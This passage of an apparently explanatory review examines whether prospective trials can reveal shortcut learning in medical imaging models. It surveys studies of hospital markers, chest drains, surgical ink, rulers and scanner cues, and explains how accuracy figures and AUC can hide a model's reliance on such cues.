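# Can prospective trials reveal shortcut learning in medical imaging models?

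## What shortcut learning is and what a prospective trial measures

In medical imaging, shortcut learning occurs when a model predicts a disease from image features that accompany the disease but are not part of it. For example, a model might flag pneumonia on chest X-rays partly by recognising a small metal marker that technicians at one hospital place in the corner of the image to tell left from right. If that hospital sees far more pneumonia than the other hospitals in the data, the marker predicts pneumonia quite well, and a model that uses it will score well on new X-rays from the same hospitals. The example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They had trained the network that picked out the marker to identify the hospital, and they inferred the marker's use for pneumonia.

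Zech and colleagues wanted such models tested prospectively at a variety of sites. A prospective trial enrols patients first and then checks how the model performs on them. It does not by itself show which part of the image the model responds to.

### Shortcuts, cues and reliance

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" for a number of failures that researchers had been describing separately. Older names are still used, including spurious correlation, confounding and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very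 well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the layout changes it does no better than random guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all fit the training pictures, so testing on more pictures of the same sort cannot show which rule the network learned.

A shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label in the available data from an image feature that is not a sign of the disease, such as a metal marker. This feature is called the cue. Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a model learns random noise in its training images and therefore does badly on new images, even those from the same hospital. A model that uses a shortcut still does well on new images from the same hospital, because they contain the cue too.

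A model's reliance on a cue is the change in its output when someone adds or removes the cue and keeps the rest of the image the same. An image can therefore contain a cue that the model does not use. Suppose a technician digitally paints out the marker and the model's pneumonia score falls from 0.8 to 0.5. On that image, the model relied on the marker for 0.3 of its score. Routine ultrasound comes close to this experiment, because sonographers freeze the picture and then place text and measuring marks, called calipers, on top of it. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that a model for outlining fetal organs shifted its outlines as these marks were added to the same frozen picture.

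Developers usually begin with an in-distribution test, which uses new patients drawn from the same mix of patients, equipment and practices as the training data. An external test uses patients from other hospitals. It can expose a shortcut if the cue is absent there or appears in different patients, but other hospitals may not differ in either way. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* that a cohort from elsewhere may still share scanners, image processing and referral habits with the training hospital.

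A test for shortcut learning, wherever it takes place, needs discordant patients, who have the disease without the cue or the cue without the disease. Concordant patients have both or neither. A model that relies on the marker and a model that relies on the lungs give the same answers on concordant patients, so adding more of them doesn't help the tester tell the two models apart.

### Three kinds of cue

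Lin and colleagues sort the known cues by where they come from, and a similar grouping serves here.

Some cues come from how staff take the image, such as the make of scanner, the marker, or the projection (the patient's position relative to the beam). Patients who are too ill to stand are X-rayed lying down, so a supine view alone suggests a sicker patient. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, gives this as an example of a feature that may be easier for a model to learn than the disease.

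Other cues come from what clinicians have already done. Dermatologists circle a suspicious mole in ink or lay a ruler beside it. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is often easier to see than the collapse. Staff use portable scanners at the bedside for patients they judge too unstable to move. *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) lists the markers on portable scans and chest tubes among the features that models use in place of the pathology. These cues are absent before clinicians act, when a model could help. A model that relies on drains may miss an untreated pneumothorax in a patient who walks into an emergency department.

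*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' pneumothorax model reached an AUC (a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the model relied on drains, but it does not measure reliance as defined above, because the two sets of images come from different patients. Doctors do not place drains at random, so the two groups probably differ in more than the drain.

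The remaining cues are attributes of the patient that correlate with disease, such as age and sex. A model can estimate a patient's age from the image alone. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained a model to find fluid around the lungs, then used its internal features to predict the patients' ages. The average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which models predicted race from several types of scan when human experts could not.

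Phuntsho and colleagues distinguish between encoding such information (cue encoding) and relying on it (cue reliance). Brown and colleagues found a clear example of the difference in a skin-disease model. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, and the model encoded age strongly and performed unevenly across ages. Varying how much age information the model encoded did not systematically change this unevenness, even though the earlier findings had all suggested a shortcut.

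### Where legitimate context ends

Doctors routinely use context, such as the higher rates of breast cancer in women and of melanoma in people with lighter skin, and they would be worse at their jobs if they ignored it. Brown and colleagues warn that removing such information from a model may likewise harm its clinical performance. They treat the effect of an attribute like age as the sum of a biological part and a shortcut part, and they count an effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

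Definitions of a shortcut vary. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) says a shortcut exploits a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal relation to the task. Geirhos and colleagues instead define a shortcut by its behaviour, as a rule that passes in-distribution tests but fails on systematically different data. They concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

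A model can count as a shortcut learner under one of these definitions but not another. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that detects drains rather than the disease might perform well at many external sites and never fail the behavioural test. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the journal version of the study by Zech and colleagues, acknowledges that models that exploit common medical practice may generalise well and still have limited clinical use. It is still disputed whether relying on a cue that keeps working is a fault.

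Phuntsho and colleagues observe that forcing a model to ignore scanner, hospital and workflow may remove a shortcut, useful information, or both, because these factors may be correlated with image artefacts and also with disease severity or lesion visibility. It seems more practical to measure how much a model relies on a cue before debating whether it should, since the measurement doesn't require agreement on that question.

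### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one.

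Suppose a group of hospitals X-rays 200 patients, half of them with pneumonia, and the metal marker appears as follows.

| | Marker in the image | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 90 | 10 |
| No pneumonia | 10 | 90 |

A model that uses only the marker flags 90 of the 100 pneumonia patients, a sensitivity of 90%, and does not flag 90 of the 100 others, a specificity of 90%. The AUC is the probability that the model correctly ranks two patients drawn at random, one from each row, with a tie counting as half. In 81% of such pairs, only the pneumonia patient has the marker, so the model ranks the two correctly. In 18%, both or neither have it, so they tie. The AUC is therefore 0.81 plus 0.09, or 0.90.

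These results would look respectable even though the model ignores the lungs. It misclassifies all 20 discordant patients and no one else, but they make up only a tenth of the sample. At a hospital where the marker appears on half of all X-rays regardless of diagnosis, the same model would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 50% and an AUC of 0.5. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) describes the same problem with scanners, where a model that tells two manufacturers apart can classify its training set perfectly but gets only 50% right once each manufacturer supplies half the images of each class.

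An average can hide poor performance on one group even when no shortcut is involved. In another of Kooi's examples, a model detects every case of a disease on images from manufacturer A and half the cases on images from manufacturer B. Overall sensitivity is 95% if A supplies 90% of the cases and 55% if B does, although the model is the same.

High scores from newer models may also reflect shortcuts. Pedersen and colleagues examined MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and the text of medical reports. With a simple classifier on top, it reached an AUC of 0.839 for pneumothorax, but its inner layers showed patterns consistent with using chest drains as a shortcut.

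### What each type of study measures

In a retrospective test, researchers run the model on a hospital's existing images and compare its output with the recorded diagnoses. This is inexpensive and allows large samples, but often doesn't involve an outside hospital. Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models, which are large models pretrained for reuse across many tasks, to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them, about a quarter.

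A prospective accuracy study enrols patients first and then compares the model's output with a reference diagnosis, for instance from a more detailed scan. Because the researchers set the entry criteria beforehand, they cannot pick convenient cases afterwards, and the model is tested on the blurred and awkward images of routine work. However, a prospective study is external only if it takes place somewhere other than where the training data came from. If it is run at the hospital that supplied those data, it may still be an in-distribution test, with images that differ only in when they were taken.

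Shadow running, or a silent trial, means running the model on live patients without showing clinicians its output, so that it cannot influence care. Phuntsho and colleagues mention a silent trial of EAGLE, a model that analyses tumour samples. EAGLE reached an AUC of 0.890 on 197 samples. The trial used thresholds that the developers had chosen on an earlier cohort.

A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or sites by chance to care with or without the model, then compares outcomes such as missed diagnoses or time to treatment. It is the best of these designs for finding out whether the model changes care. However, it randomises only access to the model, so the marker is as closely associated with pneumonia in one group as in the other.

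Once clinicians see the output, a study measures how they perform with the model, and they may hide the effect of a shortcut or make it worse. A radiologist who sees clear lungs may dismiss an alarm that the marker set off, in which case the trial records no harm, while a tired one may defer to it. In both cases, it would be hard to tell from the result whether the model relied on a shortcut.

Whether a model works at a particular hospital is a separate question from whether it works by using signs of the disease in the image, and a single accuracy figure often does not separate the two. A good prospective study can answer the first question for that hospital's patients, equipment and practices. The marker-only model would pass such a study at the hospitals in the table, even though it ignores the disease. A model that does use signs of the disease may still work badly at a hospital whose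 scanner produces poor images.

To find out whether a model relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue or test the model on enough discordant patients, in whom the cue and the disease don't match. Two easier checks can at least suggest a problem. A metadata baseline is a simple predictor that uses only how, where and on what device staff took the image. If it scores nearly as well as the model, the model's score is weak evidence that it uses the lungs. A negative control is an input that shouldn't contain enough information for a sound model to make the diagnosis, such as a chest X-ray with the lungs masked. A model that still detects pneumonia in that image must be using information from outside the lungs.

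## What comparisons between hospitals and datasets found

Much of the evidence for shortcut learning in medical imaging comes from retrospective comparisons, in which researchers train a model on images from some hospitals, test it on images from others, and look for the reason when the scores differ. These studies show which kinds of tests a model can pass by using a shortcut.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

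Zech and colleagues assembled 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient network. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. The models had the following AUCs.

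| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' parts separately. Pooling raises the AUC because it adds pairs of patients from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied more than 90% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled set, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the patients without pneumonia. So in roughly 74% of all pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can rank all of these pairs correctly without using any information from the lungs.

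Zech and colleagues later tested a rule that ignores the image and gives every patient the average pneumonia rate of their hospital. It scored 0.861. The rule gets the 74% of pairs right and ties on nearly all the rest, and each tie counts as half.

The jointly trained model did even better on the mixed pairs. Its overall AUC of 0.931, together with its scores within each hospital, implies that it ranked about 98% of them correctly. A learned shortcut may not explain all of this. The model trained only on Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the pooled set, higher than at either hospital alone, even though it was trained on no NIH images and so could not have learned that pneumonia was rare there. Mount Sinai's patients may have looked sicker, since most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients.

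The 0.931 figure overstated how well the model could tell patients apart within any one hospital, which makes the fall to 0.815 at Indiana misleading. The model did better at Indiana than it did within either training hospital, and better than the two single-hospital models did at Indiana, though Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases leave a wide margin of error (0.745 to 0.885).

Zech and colleagues assembled five new cohorts to test whether unequal pneumonia rates between hospitals encourage a model to learn which hospital an image came from. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of the combined patients had pneumonia. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The team trained a model on each cohort, then tested it on held-out patients with the same split of cases and on the Indiana images.

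| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well at Indiana as internally. An imbalance in either direction raised the internal score and lowered the external one. The rise is well established, but the fall at Indiana is less certain because the confidence interval for the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps with that of the model most skewed towards Mount Sinai (0.552 to 0.730). This experiment is still better evidence of a shortcut than the comparison of the natural datasets, because the cohorts differed by design in only one respect.

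A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal markers strongly influenced its predictions, but it could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Painting out the marker would therefore leave many other cues.

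The same problem can arise inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common in the ward X-rays (41.1%) than in the emergency ones (32.8%).

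A trial confined to Mount Sinai would include this cue, but in these data it would have helped a model very little. The wards supplied 93% of the portable images, so a rule based only on the department would have an AUC of about 0.51. Zech and colleagues did not test whether their pneumonia model used the cue. Such a cue would help a model much more at a hospital that sends its sickest patients to one scanner and its healthiest to another.

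### COVID-19 data from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from a public collection of images from scientific papers and websites, and their negative X-rays from the older NIH collection. Every systematic difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so the training data contained no discordant patients.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive and 112,120 negative images. They assembled a second dataset with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from a single region of Spain. They expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts, although its negative images came from one hospital and an earlier period. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on both.

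The models did almost perfectly on new images from their own dataset and much worse on images from the other. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a dissertation that contains a later version of the study, gives the AUCs. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for models trained on the first dataset, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for models trained on the Spanish dataset. The first drop removed about half of the models' advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs showed the same pattern, including some that other researchers had built specifically for COVID-19.

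The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They did this to test whether the drop might be due to less visible disease in the Spanish images rather than to shortcut learning. Images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish patients were classed as positive by a laboratory test, and some may have had normal-looking lungs.

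Heat maps of the influential parts of the image had highlighted the left-right markers, so the researchers tested the markers' effect directly by swapping them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50% on the negative image, and fell from over 99.99% to about 99% on the positive one. These shifts were far larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size, and a further test on a random sample of images confirmed that the models used the markers.

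The marker changed the odds on the negative image about a millionfold. But at a threshold of 50%, neither image in this pair would have changed category, so a study that recorded only the model's yes-or-no outputs would have missed the effect.

Cropping the images to their central 75% removed text markers, but models trained on the cropped images did no better on external data. DeGrave suggests that these models relied on other cues, such as the patient's position or the image's overall brightness.

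The researchers then built a third dataset, with positive and negative patients from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the first Spanish dataset, but models trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the external images, compared with 0.70 for the earlier models. Both sets of models were tested on the same external images, so a harder test cannot explain the difference. This is considerably stronger evidence of shortcuts than the original drop.

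Some shortcuts may still work in an external test. In both original datasets, men made up a larger share of the positive patients than of the negative ones, and networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at either source with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both datasets. A model that used these cues would keep some of its accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

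DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. This goes somewhat beyond what they measured. They showed that the models could have used sex as a cue and that it would have helped, but they didn't show how much the models used it.

### Chest drains and pneumothorax

COVID-19 developers created their problem by combining unrelated datasets. Chest drains create a similar one in ordinary hospital data.

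*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reported that a model trained on the NIH collection detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.94 in cases with drains and 0.77 in cases without. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors had noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the remaining pneumothorax cases in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The model's overall AUC of 0.87 therefore mostly described its performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. It was worse at finding untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal.

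Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with a model trained on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford. They used 300 patients with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. The AUC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax patient had a drain and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images, which the model had not trained on, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66.

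Both scores fell at the new hospital, but the gap between them roughly doubled. Drains were still a useful cue there, so an external test made up mainly of patients with drains would have made the model look fairly robust.

Severity may explain some of the gap, since a pneumothorax that doctors leave undrained may be smaller and harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a comparable gap in a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, a difference that can be explained without a treatment device.

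*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a difference in how accurately models detected pneumothorax in men and women, who had drains at different rates. The difference was statistically significant in the original data, but not after the researchers balanced the test data by the presence of drains. They concluded that drains caused much of the gap. Balancing by drains may also have balanced disease severity, so the result does not entirely rule out severity as the explanation.

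### Hip fractures in matched patients

Researchers can use matching to look for shortcuts within the original hospital's data. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied it to 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. The image model had an AUC of 0.78.

They also built predictors that did not use the image. One used only details of hospital routine, such as the scanner, the department and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. It reached 0.89, considerably better than the image model, and adding the image did not improve it. Networks could also predict much of this information from the X-ray, identifying the scanner model perfectly and recognising priority orders with an AUC of 0.79.

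To find out how much the fracture model depended on such information, the researchers matched each of the 207 fracture images in the test with an image without a fracture from a patient with similar recorded characteristics. If patients with and without fractures have the same ages, symptoms and scanners, a model can't use those variables to tell them apart.

With randomly selected comparison patients, the model's AUC was 0.77. Matching by age and sex left it almost unchanged, at 0.76. When the researchers also matched by body mass index, pain and recent falls, it dropped to 0.67. When they added the hospital variables to the matching, it fell to 0.52, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, which is indistinguishable from chance.

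A study that matched only by age and sex would have found nothing wrong. Matching can only reveal a model's reliance on recorded variables or on cues closely tied to them.

The model was also fairly crude. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have blurred fine fracture lines, and trained only the last step of a network already trained on everyday photographs. They had 572 fracture images for training. Such a model may rely on shortcuts because it cannot detect the fracture itself well enough.

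Badgeley and colleagues found a counterexample when they ran the same test on a model by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide. It scored 0.99 with both random and matched comparison patients. Gale and colleagues had about twice as many training images, with a higher share of fractures, and their system zoomed in on the hip joint at high resolution. The test was less demanding because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match by, but the result is still good evidence that a model can perform extremely well without relying on the matched variables.

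The hip study also suggests that clinicians may count the same information twice when they combine a model's score with what they know about the patient. For example, a doctor may take a recent fall into account when the score already reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score and the patient's details as though they were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

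### Predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which the images should not show (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). The models were surprisingly accurate. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the study used more than 25,000 X-rays and that the models' cues included differences in equipment and location.

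The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study with several clinical centres. Koback, Hill and colleagues had earlier identified the centre from X-rays in the same collection with over 95% accuracy (*Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, 2024). They also found that patients and their outcomes varied significantly between centres. If people in one city drink more beer, a model that recognises that city's clinic can partly predict who drinks beer.

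Beer drinkers may also differ from abstainers in age, sex or weight, some of which could affect how a knee looks, so equipment may not have supplied all the information. The result still shows that a model's accuracy on new patients is poor evidence that the image contains a sign of the outcome. According to Dartmouth Health, attempts to remove the cues were only marginally successful because the models learned others instead. The models could learn the year of the X-ray, for example.

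### Newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that foundation models still encode a great deal of information about hospitals and scanners. These models learn from larger and more varied datasets than the networks in the studies above, which might make them less dependent on the practices of any one hospital.

*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compared tissue images from several scanners. In most of the models, images grouped by scanner, even though images of the same specimen should have been closest to each other. Numerical tests showed that one model, UNI, was also sensitive to the scanner, although a plot of its features had suggested otherwise.

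Chest X-ray models also encode information about an image's source. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using the models' internal features identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 85.7% accuracy and the institution from 37 with 46.6%. The study also measured how closely pairs of models agreed on each of 2,500 X-rays. The dataset an image came from accounted for 48% of the variation in agreement, and the medical findings accounted for 10%.

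None of this shows that the models use the information to make diagnoses. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 models on images of blood cells. All of them encoded the scanner almost perfectly, and on average more clearly than the type of cell. Performance fell on images from other datasets, but how clearly a model encoded the scanner did not predict how much its performance fell. The test was unlikely to find such a relationship, because all the models' scores for encoding the scanner were so close to the maximum.

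Phuntsho and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang that comes closer to measuring reliance. Zhang adjusted UNI's features to remove information about the hospital. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The model evidently didn't need the hospital information for most of its performance on the disease task, although the adjusted model could still have used other shortcuts.

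Newer chest X-ray models also seem to perform better when a drain is visible. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Sourget and colleagues in which this was true of six models trained on both images and text. Pedersen and colleagues' own study of MedCLIP found a small difference, with an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without.

This does not necessarily mean MedCLIP depends less on drains than the 2019 model. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have also divided the patients without pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. In a group where everyone has a drain, drains cannot help a model tell which patients have pneumothorax, so a model that relied heavily on them might show only a small gap. The drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, which were assigned by software, were also unreliable. When the researchers looked at five of the images, they found drains in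 three that the software had marked as having none.

### What a drop in performance can mean

A model may do worse at a new hospital because a shortcut it relied on is missing there. It may also do worse because the new hospital has blurrier images, patients with milder disease, or a different rule for deciding who counts as ill. The last two were concerns in the study by Zech and colleagues. Their Indiana X-rays came entirely from outpatients, and their software for labelling Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

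Differences in the mix of cases can mislead comparisons between groups of patients in a similar way. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addressed this by selecting the same combination of findings and labels for every demographic group. Researchers comparing hospitals could do the same if they had enough patients and the labels meant the same thing at each hospital.

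A drop in performance is more informative when researchers rule out other causes and then change the suspected one. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), Janizek, Erion and DeGrave trained a model on X-rays from Stanford and tested it on X-rays from another hospital system. The same software had labelled both sets, which removed one likely source of differences. They suspected that the model used the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam usually enters through the front of the chest when staff use a portable scanner, so images taken this way tend to come from sicker patients. In the Stanford data, though, pneumonia was less common in images taken from the front (2.1%) than in those taken from behind (3.9%).

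Janizek and colleagues trained a second network to predict the beam's direction from the pneumonia score, and trained the pneumonia model to make those predictions fail. The resulting model did better on the external images than one trained in the usual way, which suggests that reliance on the beam's direction had caused part of the original model's drop in performance.

When a model's score doesn't drop at a new hospital, the result is also hard to interpret. Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 internally and 0.756 at Indiana, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the Indiana test included only 39 pneumonia cases, so it could easily have missed a real decline. Even a larger test could miss a shortcut if a cue such as a chest drain is just as useful at the new hospital.

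Easier external cases can also hide the loss of a shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained and tested on messy labels might score higher on an external set in which a doctor has picked out clear examples of sick and healthy patients. If the same model could no longer use a shortcut on that set, the easier cases could offset the loss and leave its AUC unchanged.

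## What experiments that add or remove the cue found

A model may do worse at a new hospital for reasons other than the loss of a cue. Researchers can rule out most of them by changing the cue in an image and nothing else. If a mole gets a higher melanoma score after someone draws on the skin beside it, the patient's age, disease severity and hospital can't explain the rise, because none of them changed. The difference between the two scores measures how much the model relies on the ink for that image.

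These experiments also supply cases that ordinary data may lack, where the cue and the diagnosis don't match. A clinic may have very few photos of harmless moles with ink around them, but researchers can draw ink around as many harmless moles as the test needs.

### Surgical ink

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma model approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 107 nevi (harmless moles) and 23 melanomas with and without gentian violet, a surgical ink. They also cropped the images around the lesion to remove the ink.

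| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Nevi wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink added 41 false alarms among the same 107 nevi. The model also detected the one melanoma it had missed without ink, but one case is too few to show a benefit.

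The AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though specificity almost halved. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ink raised the scores of nevi and melanomas together. A study that reported only the AUC would have made the ink look almost harmless. Inking only the nevi would probably have lowered the AUC much more, and inking only the melanomas might have raised it.

Cropping is a less precise test than adding ink because it also removes the surrounding skin and any hair on it, and makes the lesion fill more of the picture. The model wrongly flagged 17 nevi in the images without ink but only 3 in the cropped ones, and ink could not have caused that difference of 14. Comparing the inked images with the cropped ones would therefore overstate the ink's effect as 55 additional false alarms instead of 41.

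Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been common in the melanoma training images, leading the model to associate ink with melanoma. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Ink might instead have been rare in the training images, and the model might have treated the unfamiliar violet patch as part of an abnormal lesion. The model's output depends on the ink in both cases, but only the learned association is a shortcut.

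### The ruler story

Many articles about AI mention a skin-cancer model that had learned to rely on rulers. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, for example, presents this as an established finding. Alex's 2023 blog post *AI and the ruler* quotes a more elaborate version, in which an examination of the model showed that a ruler influenced it more than anything else in the picture.

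Alex traced the ruler story to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a short reply by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) to two letters in a dermatology journal. They wrote that their algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant" because images with rulers in their dataset were more likely to be malignant. Roberto Novoa, a co-author, said much the same in *The artificial brain as doctor*, a Dermatology Times interview about a Stanford model that had performed about as well as 21 dermatologists. Neither account reports the size of the effect or describes a test that added or removed rulers.

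A model that did not use rulers at all could have produced the same observation. Dermatologists tend to measure lesions that worry them, so images with rulers show cancer more often, and any model that recognises cancer will flag those images more often. To show that the ruler mattered, the researchers would have had to compare the model's output on equally harmless lesions with and without one, or on the same image before and after adding one. Their explanation may well be right, but they did not publish results from either test.

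A heat map would not have shown whether the model relied on the cue either. *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing skin conditions, reports that its heat maps consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner of the image because the heat-map method responds strongly to sharp edges. A highlighted ruler may therefore not mean that the model relied on it.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, measured the effect of scale bars, though in a different model from the one in the story. They digitally added bars in the styles of several manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, again 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, which gave them six sets of images with bars and one without.

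Without a bar, the model had a specificity of 87.9%, wrongly flagging 13 of the 107 nevi. Four of the six bars reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, so the model flagged at least 60 nevi with each of them and all 107 with the worst. Sensitivity was at most 95.7% with every bar, so the model missed at least one melanoma even with the bar that made it flag every nevus.

The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity, so the model reacted to some ruler designs and not others. Two of the bars also significantly reduced the AUC, one of them to 0.520, barely better than chance. Ink had mostly raised the scores together, but these bars also disrupted their ranking.

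Adding a digital scale bar to a picture is a slightly different test from placing a ruler on the skin. Software can add the bar without changing the rest of the picture, so a change in the model's score must come from the bar. A real ruler can press on the skin, cast a shadow or affect the camera's focus and exposure, and the photographer may step back to fit it in. A test with real rulers would measure all these effects together, which is closer to what happens in a clinic but harder to interpret. The digital bar may also be sharper than a real ruler, which may affect the score.

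*Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), a later study of ways to make melanoma models less dependent on ink and rulers, used the same kind of image, in a set from Heidelberg University with electronically added rulers. A model that passes a test on such images might still react to a real ruler laid on the skin.

### Coloured patches beside harmless moles

Some images in a large public archive of skin lesions show a colour calibration chart as a coloured patch near the edge. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found patches in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images they downloaded and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. An ordinary test on these images cannot show how a model classifies a cancer with a patch beside it, because there are no such images among them.

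Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network on the archive and then edited the test images. They removed patches from benign images with an inpainting model, which fills a gap with plausible skin. They also cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into 361 malignant ones, leaving out cases in which the patch covered part of the lesion. They also trained a second classifier on images with the patches removed and tested it the same way.

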